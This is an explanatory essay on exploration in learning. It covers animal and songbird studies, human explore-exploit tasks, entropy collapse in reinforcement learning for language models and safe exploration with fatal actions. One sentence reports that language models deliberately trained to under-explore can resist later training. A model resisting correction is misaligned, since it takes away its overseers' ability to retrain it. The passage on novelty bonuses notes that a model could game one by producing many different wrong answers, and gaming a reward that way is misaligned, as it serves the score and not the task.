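*The Predictably Unpredictable Operant* (Neuringer and Jensen, 2012) describes rats that earned food by pressing a left lever, a key and a right lever in that order. When the food stopped, the rats responded much less. The old sequence was still their most common one, but sequences they had hardly ever tried now made up a larger share. Human volunteers did the same in a similar experiment. Animals also tend to vary their behavior more when rewards are rare, and less as a reward gets nearer. Even the bacterium *E. coli* swims straight while food becomes more concentrated, and is more likely to tumble in random directions when food becomes scarcer.

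Epsilon-greedy with a constant epsilon doesn't explore more after failure than after success. Varying behavior more after failure is useful if a good action can stop working, but it won't lead a well-fed animal to a better option elsewhere.

### Pigeons that earned food by varying

Page and Neuringer (1985) tested whether animals can also learn to vary their behavior. Their pigeons pecked a left or right key eight times per trial, which allows 2⁸ = 256 sequences. In one condition, a sequence brought food only if it differed from each of the last 50. A pigeon with a perfect memory could earn food every time by rotating through 51 sequences. A pigeon that pecked at random would earn food on about 82% of trials, or (255/256)⁵⁰, without remembering anything.

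The pigeons varied their peck sequences a lot. Missing out on food can itself cause variation, so Page and Neuringer then fed each bird on the same trials as before, whatever it pecked. The birds repeated themselves much more, and varied again when the researchers restored the original rule. In another test, they learned to vary their sequences when the keys were blue and to repeat one fixed sequence when the keys were red.

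Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, accept that the effect is reliable but doubt that the food strengthens variation as such. Under the original rule, a bird gets no food if it soon repeats a sequence that has just produced food, but it can still get food for sequences it has neglected. That alone could keep the bird switching, much as growing bonuses for neglected actions keep Even-Dar and Mansour's deterministic agent switching. The comparison condition doesn't rule this out, because a bird in that condition can keep repeating one sequence and still get food.

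The two sides also disagree about what the effect of pauses means. When pigeons had to produce a sequence that differed from the last two, fewer than 32% of their sequences qualified if they could peck freely, but about 75% did if the lights went out for two seconds after each peck. Neuringer takes such results as a sign that the birds choose by chance, since pauses should make earlier pecks harder to remember. Nergaard and Holth reply that delay usually weakens the effect of reward, so variation differs from other behavior that reward strengthens.

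On either account, the pigeons had no better action to discover. They earned food for varying their behavior, much as a maximum-entropy agent earns a bonus for policy entropy. The experiment shows that animals can adjust how much they vary, but not that they use variation to find better actions.

### A brain circuit that makes song vary

Songbirds offer a more direct test. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises for weeks, until its variable early attempts become a close copy. Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005) investigated where this variation comes from in *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*. One pathway in the bird's brain produces the song. Another runs through the basal ganglia, structures that help animals learn movements, and feeds into the song pathway through a small region called LMAN.

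The researchers silenced LMAN in young birds by injecting a drug. When the birds began to sing again, typically within about an hour, their songs were highly repetitive. Across 25 syllables from six birds, the average variability score fell from 0.46 to 0.26, below that of adults singing alone. The effect was temporary, and one bird's song was as variable as before by the next day.

The young birds' song pathway could already produce a steady song, so clumsiness alone does not explain their variation. Earlier researchers had damaged LMAN permanently and also found that song became repetitive, but the song pathway could have changed in the days before those birds sang again. That explanation is unlikely here because the effect was quick and reversible. The experiment does not show whether LMAN supplies the variation itself or controls randomness that arises in the song pathway.

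LMAN cells also fired in a different pattern each time a bird sang, with an average correlation of 0.05 between renditions, compared with 0.90 for cells in the song pathway of adults. But in 13 of 17 cells, firing was not completely random relative to the song. Ölveczky and colleagues suggest that LMAN may also push the song towards its target, which would make the exploration partly directed.

Kao, Doupe and Brainard (2005), in *Contributions of an avian basal ganglia-forebrain circuit to real-time modulation of song*, found that this circuit still affects song in adult birds. Stimulating LMAN during singing immediately changed specific features of the song, and destroying it stopped the birds from adjusting how much their song varied. Koparkar, Warren and colleagues (2024), in *Lesions in a songbird vocal circuit increase variability in song syntax*, found that damage to one vocal circuit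 made the order of syllables more variable, so not every part of the song system adds variation.

### Learning after the song has settled

An adult finch's song sounds almost the same every time, but small differences remain. *Performance variability enables adaptive plasticity of 'crystallized' adult birdsong* (Tumer and Brainard, 2007) tested whether birds can learn from these differences. A computer measured the pitch of one syllable as adult Bengalese finches sang, and played a burst of noise when the pitch was on the wrong side of a threshold. The birds quickly shifted the pitch of that syllable to avoid the noise, without changing the rest of the song.

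UCSF, the researchers' university, reports in *Songbirds offer clues to highly practiced motor skills in humans* (2007) that the pitch returned to its original range when the noise stopped. The researchers could also move the pitch completely outside that range, but only in steps. As in Skinner's shaping, the bird needs some successful attempts to learn from, because if every rendition triggered the noise, none would be better than the rest.

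Zai, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the motor exploration in reinforcement learning*, describe this learning with a rule much like a policy-gradient method. In their model, each rendition's pitch is the sum of the bird's usual pitch, some slow fluctuations, a learned shift b and a random deviation ε. After each rendition,

new b = (1 − δ) × old b + α × R × ε,

where α is the learning rate and δ is a small leak that pulls the song back towards its usual pitch. Suppose R is −1 after a burst of noise and 0 otherwise. If noise follows an upward deviation, the rule moves b down. The average leak was 0.0003 per rendition, so after the noise stops, half of the learned shift disappears in about 2,300 renditions.

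In 18 zebra finches, the random deviations made up about 61% of the variation in pitch. The rest came from slow drift, a daily rhythm and how recently the bird had sung the syllable, and the birds apparently didn't learn from it. Because of the daily rhythm, half the birds heard more noise in the evening than in the morning, although every bird shifted its pitch away from the noise over 24-hour periods. Birds with larger random deviations improved faster (a correlation of 0.50), while the amount of other variation made no clear difference (0.06). Damage to LMAN reduced the random deviations but not the rest. Much, but not all, of the variation in a settled song therefore serves exploration.

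The finches did not make larger random deviations when the noise began, so they did not respond to failure as the rats did. They seem to have kept exploring by a steady amount, which let them learn whenever the consequences of singing changed.

A young bird has to judge its own attempts against its memory of the adult song. In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine, which carries signals about reward, in the part of the basal ganglia that young finches use for song. They compared each rendition with the previous 11. For 24 of 25 syllables, dopamine rose after renditions unusually close to the bird's eventual adult song, and for all 25 it fell after unusually distant ones. Over the next few hundred renditions, the song tended to shift toward the versions that had been followed by more dopamine.

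This pattern fits *actor-critic* learning, a type of policy-gradient method in which the agent compares each result with a prediction of how well it would do. The measurements in young birds show only a correlation. But in earlier experiments on adult birds, researchers raised the pitch of a syllable by activating dopamine fibres after high-pitched renditions.

### Practice and performance

A male finch varies his song less when he sings to a female than when he sings alone. Neuroscience News' *Practice Really Does Make Perfect* describes research that treats singing to a female as performance and singing alone as practice. In the account from UCSF, the neuroscientist Michael Brainard suggests that a bird alone is free to experiment. A poor note does him little harm then, but in front of a female it might lose him a mate.

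Fortkord and Veit (2025) found in *Social context affects sequence modification learning in birdsong* that birds can still learn when they have company. They housed six adult male Bengalese finches alone, with a female, and with another male, and played noise whenever a bird sang a particular transition between two syllables. The birds reduced the punished transition by an average of 39% when alone, 46% with a female, and 64% with a male, but these differences were not statistically significant. The researchers couldn't tell which songs the birds directed at their companions, so the birds may have learned mainly while singing to themselves.

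### Do people with more variable movements learn faster?

In 2014, Wu and colleagues reported that people whose movements varied more at the start learned faster, both from rewards and when adapting to forces that disturbed their reach. *The Statistical Determinants of the Speed of Motor Learning* (He and colleagues, 2016) questions how widely this applies. It suggests that variation may have helped because the forces were complicated and people had to explore before they could fine-tune their movements. Simpler corrections may not require exploration.

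*Predicting explorative motor learning using decision-making and motor noise* (2017) found the opposite. People whose movements varied more when they tried to repeat an action learned more slowly. Wu and colleagues, however, had shown people a shape to trace that was only similar to the rewarded one, so an unsteady hand could stray onto the rewarded shape by accident. People in the 2017 study had no visual guide.

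Comparisons between people are also hard to interpret because those with variable movements often start out worse and have more room to improve. *The online and offline effects of changing movement timing variability during training* (2022) avoids this problem by telling one group to vary the timing of their finger movements. That group improved relatively little, but the instruction also changed the task.

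The finch results suggest that variation may help only if the learner can connect it to the result, which would be one reason for the conflict. For example, someone who deliberately aims a little to the left can do so again if the throw succeeds, but someone whose hand trembles may not know what to repeat.

Zai and colleagues also asked 14 people to repeat the syllable "da" while avoiding noise triggered by their pitch. Unlike the finches, people varied their pitch more once the noise began. Half of their sudden jumps in pitch came soon after a burst of noise, compared with about a fifth expected by chance. This is modest evidence that people, like rats, vary more after failure.

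### One choice left, or six

When a person picks an option that looks worse, it may be exploration, carelessness or a general liking for unfamiliar things. Wilson and colleagues (2014) separated these with the *Horizon Task*, which changes how many choices remain. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, repeated the main test with 65 students:

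1. In each game, the student faces two slot machines with different average payouts.
2. The program dictates the first four choices. The student sees either two results from each machine, or one from one machine and three from the other.
3. The student then has either one free choice or six.
4. The researchers compare the first free choice in short and long games.

A student with only one choice left can't use what they learn from it, but a student with six left can use what they learn from the first to improve the other five. The difference between short and long games therefore measures how students respond to the value of information, excluding any tendency to make mistakes or prefer the unfamiliar that is the same in both.

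When students had seen one machine only once, they chose it more often in long games than in short ones, which is directed exploration. When they had seen each machine twice, neither offered more information, but they still chose the one with the lower average more often in long games. The researchers call this random exploration. Their model adds a bonus for information, like UCB1's, and random noise, similar in role to the random draws in Thompson sampling.

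Wang and Wilson then tested whether the random choices were really random. Without telling the students, they repeated each game several minutes later with the same four opening results. A student who followed a hidden rule based on those results would choose the same machine both times, while one who picked the worse machine 30% of the time by chance would choose different machines in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the pairs of games.

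The students fell between these extremes. The researchers estimate that the opening results accounted for at least 14% of the apparent randomness, with a plausible range of 5% to 29%. Up to 86% may be truly random, but some of that could have hidden causes, such as where a student was looking.

The increase in long games may come from mistakes rather than from randomness that people add to explore, because planning six choices is harder than planning one. The random and rule-based parts grew in about the same proportion, which would happen if people gave less weight to reward differences in long games.

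Other evidence suggests that directed and random exploration are partly separate. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* (2017) found that magnetic stimulation of a region at the front of the brain affected directed but not random exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* (2020) found the same pattern for how strongly people discount later rewards. But how people explore in laboratory games may have little to do with what they are like elsewhere. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (2025) found no link between exploration in such games and personality or psychiatric measures.

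### What carries over to artificial agents

Like policy-gradient methods, songbirds need variation in order to learn, but people's directed exploration suggests that brains have other methods too.

Finches also explore on a much smaller scale than epsilon-greedy agents. A bird's pitch typically varies by about 1% around a note that is already good, while an epsilon-greedy agent sometimes replaces the whole action with a random one. If a finch replaced a tenth of its syllables with random sounds, it would sing a 20-syllable song without a mistake only about 12% of the time. Designers can copy the finch by adding small disturbances to a good action during training and reducing them when performance matters.

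The fact that animals keep exploring after they succeed is a weaker guide to whether a reinforcement learning agent should. A bird's muscles and nerve cells change with age and injury, so it has to keep correcting its song even in a constant environment. A developer, by contrast, can freeze a working policy and resume exploration only if conditions change.

A young finch also gets much richer feedback than many artificial agents. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) describes how such a learner must build its own reward by comparing what it hears with what it wants to achieve. The finch judges every syllable against its memory of the adult song, and the dopamine response follows within about a quarter of a second. The finch's method of making small changes and keeping the better ones would not open a combination lock that gives no credit for a partly correct combination.

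## How do language models explore during reinforcement learning, and why does their exploration shrink?

During reinforcement learning, a language model may get only a single score for an answer thousands of tokens long. It can still learn because developers first *pretrain* it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The resulting *base model* can already write plausible attempts at many maths and programming problems, and reinforcement learning makes the successful attempts more likely.

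In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks the model's final answer or runs the code that it wrote. The model is the agent, the text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, describe a widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization):

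1. Sample a group of answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. Give each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. Compare each answer with its group by calculating its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

4. Make the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the other answers less likely. Like PPO, GRPO limits how far an update can move the probabilities.

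If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If four are correct, each correct answer's advantage is 1 and each wrong answer's is −1, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one.

GRPO has no separate exploration rule. The model samples each token from its own probabilities, and nothing steers it towards methods it has not tried. This sampling can find correct answers because pretraining concentrates the probability on answers that make sense, and a few of those may be right. If every token were equally likely, the model would almost never produce a correct answer of any length.

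### When no answer in the group is correct

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. A group of 8 answers contains at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. For a group of 64, the probability is 47%. If every answer fails, the group average is 0 and so is every advantage, so the model learns nothing from the group under GRPO. The same is true if every answer is correct. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore gets the least training signal from the problems it most needs to learn from.

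Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes a model needs. They trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles. In one, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. They controlled how often the pretraining games showed a player switching tools after two failures, when switching had become more likely to work.

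When the games showed the switch in one of 23 such decisions, the model learned to use it in 9 of 10 reinforcement learning runs with small groups. When they showed it in one of 232 decisions or less often, the model didn't learn it in any of 90 runs. Training even reduced the small probability the model gave the switch by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key, which usually worked.

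The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won predicted which runs would succeed. A run had a 10% chance of learning the switch with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80. Extra successes in the same group added little.

This makes very large groups a poor way to use a fixed number of attempts. If an action succeeds in 10% of attempts, 512 attempts in groups of 8 give about 36 groups with a success, while the same attempts in groups of 64 give only 8. At a success rate of 1%, the difference is small, about 4.9 groups against 3.8. With the same total number of attempts in the puzzle world, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256.

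A model can learn even a rare action if it has a larger budget. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that the 90 earlier runs had missed. The model can also apply what it learns to cases it has not explored. In one run, it never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned the general rule from other obstacles. But GRPO can reinforce the right behaviour only after some version of it has succeeded somewhere.

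### Why the answers become less varied

Training also changes the probabilities the model uses to sample its next attempts. Cui and colleagues tracked this change in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the fall in policy entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. Researchers call this rapid fall in entropy *entropy collapse*, and they usually measure the average entropy of the next token, using natural logarithms.

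To explain the fall, Cui and colleagues use a simplified model in which each action has its own adjustable preference. For a small policy-gradient update with learning rate η, the change in entropy is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η × Cov( log π(a), π(a) × A(a) ),

where π(a) is the probability of action a and A(a) is its advantage, here without division by the standard deviation. The covariance is positive when the more probable actions also tend to be the better ones. Entropy then falls. It can rise if a rare action turns out to be unusually good.

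Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 60% of the time and by a rare method 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 30%. The average reward is 0.7, so both methods have an advantage of 0.3 and wrong answers have an advantage of −0.7. With a learning rate of 1, one update based on the exact averages gives the following result.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Common correct method | 60% | 67.5% |
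| Rare correct method | 10% | 9.7% |
| Wrong answers | 30% | 22.8% |

The rare method becomes less likely even though it is always correct. Each method's preference changes by its probability times its advantage, so the common method's preference rises by 0.18 and the rare one's by only 0.03. Entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.83, while the formula gives a fall of about 0.06. Further such updates widen the gap between the two methods.

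Later studies differ on how well the covariance explains real training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between entropy changes and the covariance of probabilities with advantages, and suggests this is because the theory assumes a simpler method of updating the network than developers use. But *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) correctly predicted the direction of 42 out of 44 entropy changes by using the actual changes in the model's preferences instead of estimating them from advantages. The two results are compatible if the link between preferences and entropy holds but advantages poorly predict how a modern optimizer changes the preferences.

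Some of the collapse comes from how the training is implemented. GRPO often makes several updates from the same batch of answers, which amplifies the loss of entropy. In experiments reported in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026), training with GRPO removed nearly 90% of the model's entropy, while RLOO, a similar algorithm that made only one update per batch, removed considerably less. Common training software also rounds probabilities in a way that makes increases look larger than they are. The algorithm's limit on increases then takes effect too early, which holds back rare tokens. Petrenko and colleagues suggest that this rounding may have caused some of the collapses in earlier work.

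### Trading entropy for accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that one curve fitted the relation between entropy H and accuracy R in all their experiments without special measures to preserve entropy:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, accuracy is 34% at an entropy of 0.6, 48% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. A model whose entropy has fallen to 0.1 would then have only two percentage points left to gain. Using just the first 36 training steps, Cui and colleagues predicted the final accuracy of models from one family, Qwen2.5, to within about half a percentage point in maths and two in programming.

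*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives a curve of the same form, but under strong assumptions, including a particular schedule for the learning rate. The fit does not show that a model must lose entropy to become more accurate, since training may change both at once. Cui and colleagues say the pattern may not be universal, and cite work with other models and data in which entropy behaved differently.

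### One attempt or many

To find out whether training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable, researchers use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, the average pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

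In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose to the tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

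A model given hundreds of attempts might reach a correct number by faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The base model had solved 25 of these problems and used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of them, so luck explains little of its success on these problems.

Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model sample more randomly until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Extra randomness spreads probability over many continuations and doesn't specifically restore the correct methods that training has made rare.

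They concluded that current training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions that its base model can already produce. By contrast, *distillation*, which here means training on a stronger model's worked answers, raised the whole pass@k curve. It can supply methods that the base model would almost never sample.

### Can training add new solutions?

One reply is that ordinary training runs are too short, which is the argument behind the ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project. Cai and colleagues cite evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve. The puzzle experiments suggest this might work partly because a larger budget gives rare successes more chances to appear.

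Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model can gain new abilities even when its pass@256 falls. They looked at problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total fell.

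Chen and colleagues blame the losses on *overtraining*, which means training on problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably already close to 100%. More training on the problem can't raise pass@256 much, but it can still make the model's answers less varied. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems the model failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

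This is better evidence of new ability than the total score, but a model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. A model that solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts has about a 60% chance of failing all 256. Training may therefore have made some very rare solutions common enough to see, as in the puzzle world, instead of creating new ones.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the more sceptical view for short training. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model solved after training but had failed before training when always choosing its most probable token. The base model solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 random samples per problem. Much of the benefit of short training came from better formatting, although longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

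By adding a teacher, Cai and colleagues more clearly expanded the range of problems that models could solve. They found problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then used GRPO. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 percentage points above that of the base models, while ordinary training left it 0.5 points below. But the teacher supplied new candidate solutions, much as distillation does, so the result doesn't show that the models could have found them alone.

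As of late 2026, researchers mainly disagree about how much reinforcement learning can add without a teacher. There is good evidence that ordinary training mostly makes a model's existing solutions more reliable and can cause it to lose rare ones. There is also evidence that training sometimes lets a model solve problems that the base model failed hundreds of times, so the base model's measured pass@256 is not a fixed limit on what training can achieve. Most of these tests used maths problems and open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide limited evidence about much larger models.

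### Giving rare tokens more room

A simple remedy is to loosen the limit on how much each update can raise a token's probability. PPO and GRPO normally stop reinforcing a token once its probability has risen 20% above its value when the model generated the answer. A token at 1% can then rise to only about 1.2%, while one at 90% can reach 100%. The limit therefore mainly restrains rare tokens, including those that might begin a new line of reasoning. A version called DAPO uses *asymmetric clipping*, which raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower limit at 20%.

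Two methods by Cui and colleagues act on high-covariance tokens, which contribute most to the fall in entropy. Clip-Cov leaves a random selection of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities. The table gives average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks, from *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of the verl training library.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
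|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Asymmetric clipping | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

Asymmetric clipping helped only slightly here, while the covariance methods helped more, especially in the larger model. Clipping is also hard to control. In experiments by Petrenko and colleagues, DAPO generally kept much more entropy than GRPO, but in some runs its entropy rose uncontrollably.

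### Steering entropy during training

An alternative is to add a fixed bonus for entropy, as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, but the right strength is hard to set because a few random mistakes can spoil a long answer. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives examples of models that wrote meaningless text after their entropy rose out of control.

Petrenko and colleagues therefore adjust the pressure as training proceeds. Their method, REPO, changes the advantage of each token:

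new advantage = A − β × (log π(a) − average log π).

A positive β raises the advantage of unlikely tokens and lowers that of likely ones, so rare tokens are reinforced more strongly in correct answers and penalized less in wrong ones. The program doubles a scaling factor for β when entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above. Another of their methods, ADAPO, adjusts DAPO's upper limit instead. Both methods scored higher than the algorithms they modified, in competition maths and in AppWorld, which tests models on tasks that use simulated apps.

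They also tested whether a trained model could learn a second task, training one model on maths and then AppWorld, and another in the opposite order. In both cases, models first trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those first trained with DAPO or REPO still varied their answers enough to explore it. Developers often train a model again, so this is a practical reason to preserve exploration after a model does well. Jang and colleagues reported in April 2026 that models deliberately trained to under-explore can resist later training.

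Good results don't require high entropy, however. Plain RLOO with more precise arithmetic achieved the study's best AppWorld scores, solving 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones without any entropy control.

*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Entrocraft, a method that lets developers plan how entropy should change over a whole run. Entrocraft filters the answers before each update. If entropy is too low, it drops answers with a positive advantage, so the model learns only from its mistakes for a while. Lowering the probability of a confident wrong answer spreads probability over other answers and usually raises entropy. If entropy is too high, Entrocraft drops answers with a negative advantage instead.

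Training with a constant entropy target became unstable after about 200,000 samples. As the model made fewer mistakes, the updates meant to raise entropy relied on very few answers. A target that fell steadily from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 worked best. The table compares average accuracy per attempt over long runs of a model with 4 billion parameters. AIME is a competition for strong school students.

| | MATH-500, 100,000 samples | MATH-500, 400,000 samples | AIME 2025, 100,000 samples | AIME 2025, 400,000 samples |
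|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.2% | 76.6% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| GRPO with Entrocraft | 76.9% | 79.9% | 13.1% | 16.2% |

GRPO's performance barely changed after the first 100,000 samples, while Entrocraft's continued to improve. In shorter runs, Entrocraft raised average pass@32 on three benchmarks from 74.0% to 78.2%, so it also helped when the model had 32 attempts at each problem. The best schedule still reduced exploration over time, like the shrinking epsilon that Auer and colleagues recommended for bandits.

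### Rewarding new answers

A model can increase its entropy by rewording the same solution. A novelty bonus, a form of intrinsic reward, can encourage more useful differences. Song and colleagues base the bonus on outcomes, such as the final answer to a maths problem, while Tuyls and colleagues base it on the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it uses to represent the text.

A bonus on final answers can give the model something to learn from even when every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose the model makes eight wrong attempts at a problem, seven ending in 12 and one in 15. With a bonus of 1/√N, where N is how often a final answer appears in the group, each 12 gets about 0.38 and the 15 gets 1. The model then becomes less likely to repeat the common mistake. But the bonus doesn't measure whether 15 is any better than 12, so a model could earn it by producing many different wrong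 answers.

### Training for several attempts

Developers can also train on pass@k directly. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by

k × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

times as much. With k at 8, this weight is about 7.5 for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time and 0.06 for one that it solves half the time. Ordinary training on pass@1 gives both a weight of 1. The change moves effort towards hard problems, but if the algorithm still compares each answer only with its group, it learns nothing when all the answers fail.

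Chen and colleagues use a similar weight in their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, which estimates p from the eight attempts and gives little weight to problems the model can already solve. They also give wrong answers a fixed penalty, so a group of attempts that all fail still affects training. Lowering the probability of those wrong answers leaves more probability for all other answers, including any correct ones the model has not yet sampled. The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters.

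| | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The method is slightly less accurate than GRPO on the first attempt, but it avoids GRPO's losses over many attempts. Its clearest gain over the base model was on AIME, but that gain was only three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, its pass@256 was about the same as the base model's. A developer whose users see only one answer may reasonably prefer GRPO. The extra variety is more useful when a program can check many answers, as in a search for a proof.

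### Lost entropy may be lost errors

These remedies often treat entropy as a measure of useful exploration, although entropy doesn't depend on which answers are correct. The model in the earlier example used a common correct method 60% of the time and a rare correct one 10% of the time. If it stopped making errors and kept both methods in the same proportion, its entropy would fall from 0.90 to 0.41. If it instead replaced the rare method with the common one and made as many errors as before, its entropy would be 0.61. The second model would have higher entropy, even though it makes more errors and has lost a correct method.

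Yu and colleagues tested this objection by training models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six algorithms. The algorithms that preserved more entropy did not consistently produce more accurate models. For all 12 trained models, wrong answers had higher average token entropy than correct answers to the same questions, and the difference was statistically clear for ten. Some of the entropy that training removes is therefore probably uncertainty that leads to errors.

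GTPO, another algorithm, drove entropy close to zero early in training. The larger model trained with GTPO still solved 71.0% of the MATH-500 problems when it always took its most probable token, about the same as GRPO's 71.8% and far above the base model's 36.0%. But because its answers varied less, it solved only 89.6% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64), compared with 93.0% for GRPO and 94.8% for the base model.

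Yu and colleagues also grouped correct answers by strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, which gives less weight to rarely used ones. Every trained model they could assess had lost some of this variety, retaining between 84% and almost 100% of it. Models that retained more tended to have a higher pass@64. This supports Yue and colleagues' concern about lost solutions but casts doubt on using entropy to detect the loss. The evidence is limited because Yu and colleagues ran each algorithm only once per model size and relied partly on another model's judgement to group the answers.

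Preserving entropy didn't guarantee stable training either. The larger model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% accuracy on MATH-500 within 400 steps and never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, so it almost never stated a final answer. Every answer then failed in nearly every group of samples, so the model had almost no successes from which to relearn how to finish.

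## Can an agent learn by trial and error without irreparable harm?

A robot that falls down a stairwell may not get another chance, unlike a language model that gives a wrong answer in training. Suppose an agent has ten actions at every step, and one of them ends the run for good. The agent doesn't know which one. Its preferred action is harmless, so it risks the fatal one only when it explores.

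With epsilon-greedy and epsilon at 0.01, the agent picks the fatal action with probability 0.01 / 10 = 0.001 at each step. After 1,000 steps, the chance that it has died is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The table compares this with two schedules that lower epsilon over time, where t is the step number.

| Epsilon | Dead after 1,000 steps | Dead after a million steps | Dead eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
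| 0.01 | 63% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 1/t | 53% | 76% | 100% |
| 1/t² | 16% | 16% | 16% |

With the 1/t schedule the agent still dies eventually, because the small risks add up without limit. With 1/t² it has an 84% chance of surviving for ever, but it makes so few random choices that it will probably never try most of the other actions. Every schedule for epsilon has this conflict, because random exploration gives all ten actions the same probability. If the agent is to have any chance of surviving for ever, it must also stop exploring the good actions.

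Exploring without randomness is even more dangerous here. UCB1 begins by pulling every arm once, so it takes the fatal action within ten steps. R-MAX treats every untried action as if it gave the maximum reward, so it eventually takes the fatal action too.

### Guarantees that assume a second chance

Most of the theory of exploration rules out fatal actions, usually by assuming *ergodicity*. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) defines this to mean that an agent with a suitable policy can get from any state to any other with probability 1. Even-Dar and Mansour's proofs for optimistic Q-learning need an assumption of this kind. Other proofs assume that the agent is reset at the start of each episode, and in a bandit problem actions have no lasting effect.

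In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that algorithms with such guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour to see what works. That is acceptable for choosing headlines but not for controlling a surgical robot. Developers can create the right conditions in a laboratory, but Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will meet new situations once it leaves the laboratory.

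### Why a perfect learner eventually tries everything

Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent pays a high price for optimality when the assumption fails. They consider agents that can't rule out any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value V of a policy is its expected discounted future reward, scaled so that the maximum is 1. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment,

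V* − V → 0 with probability 1,

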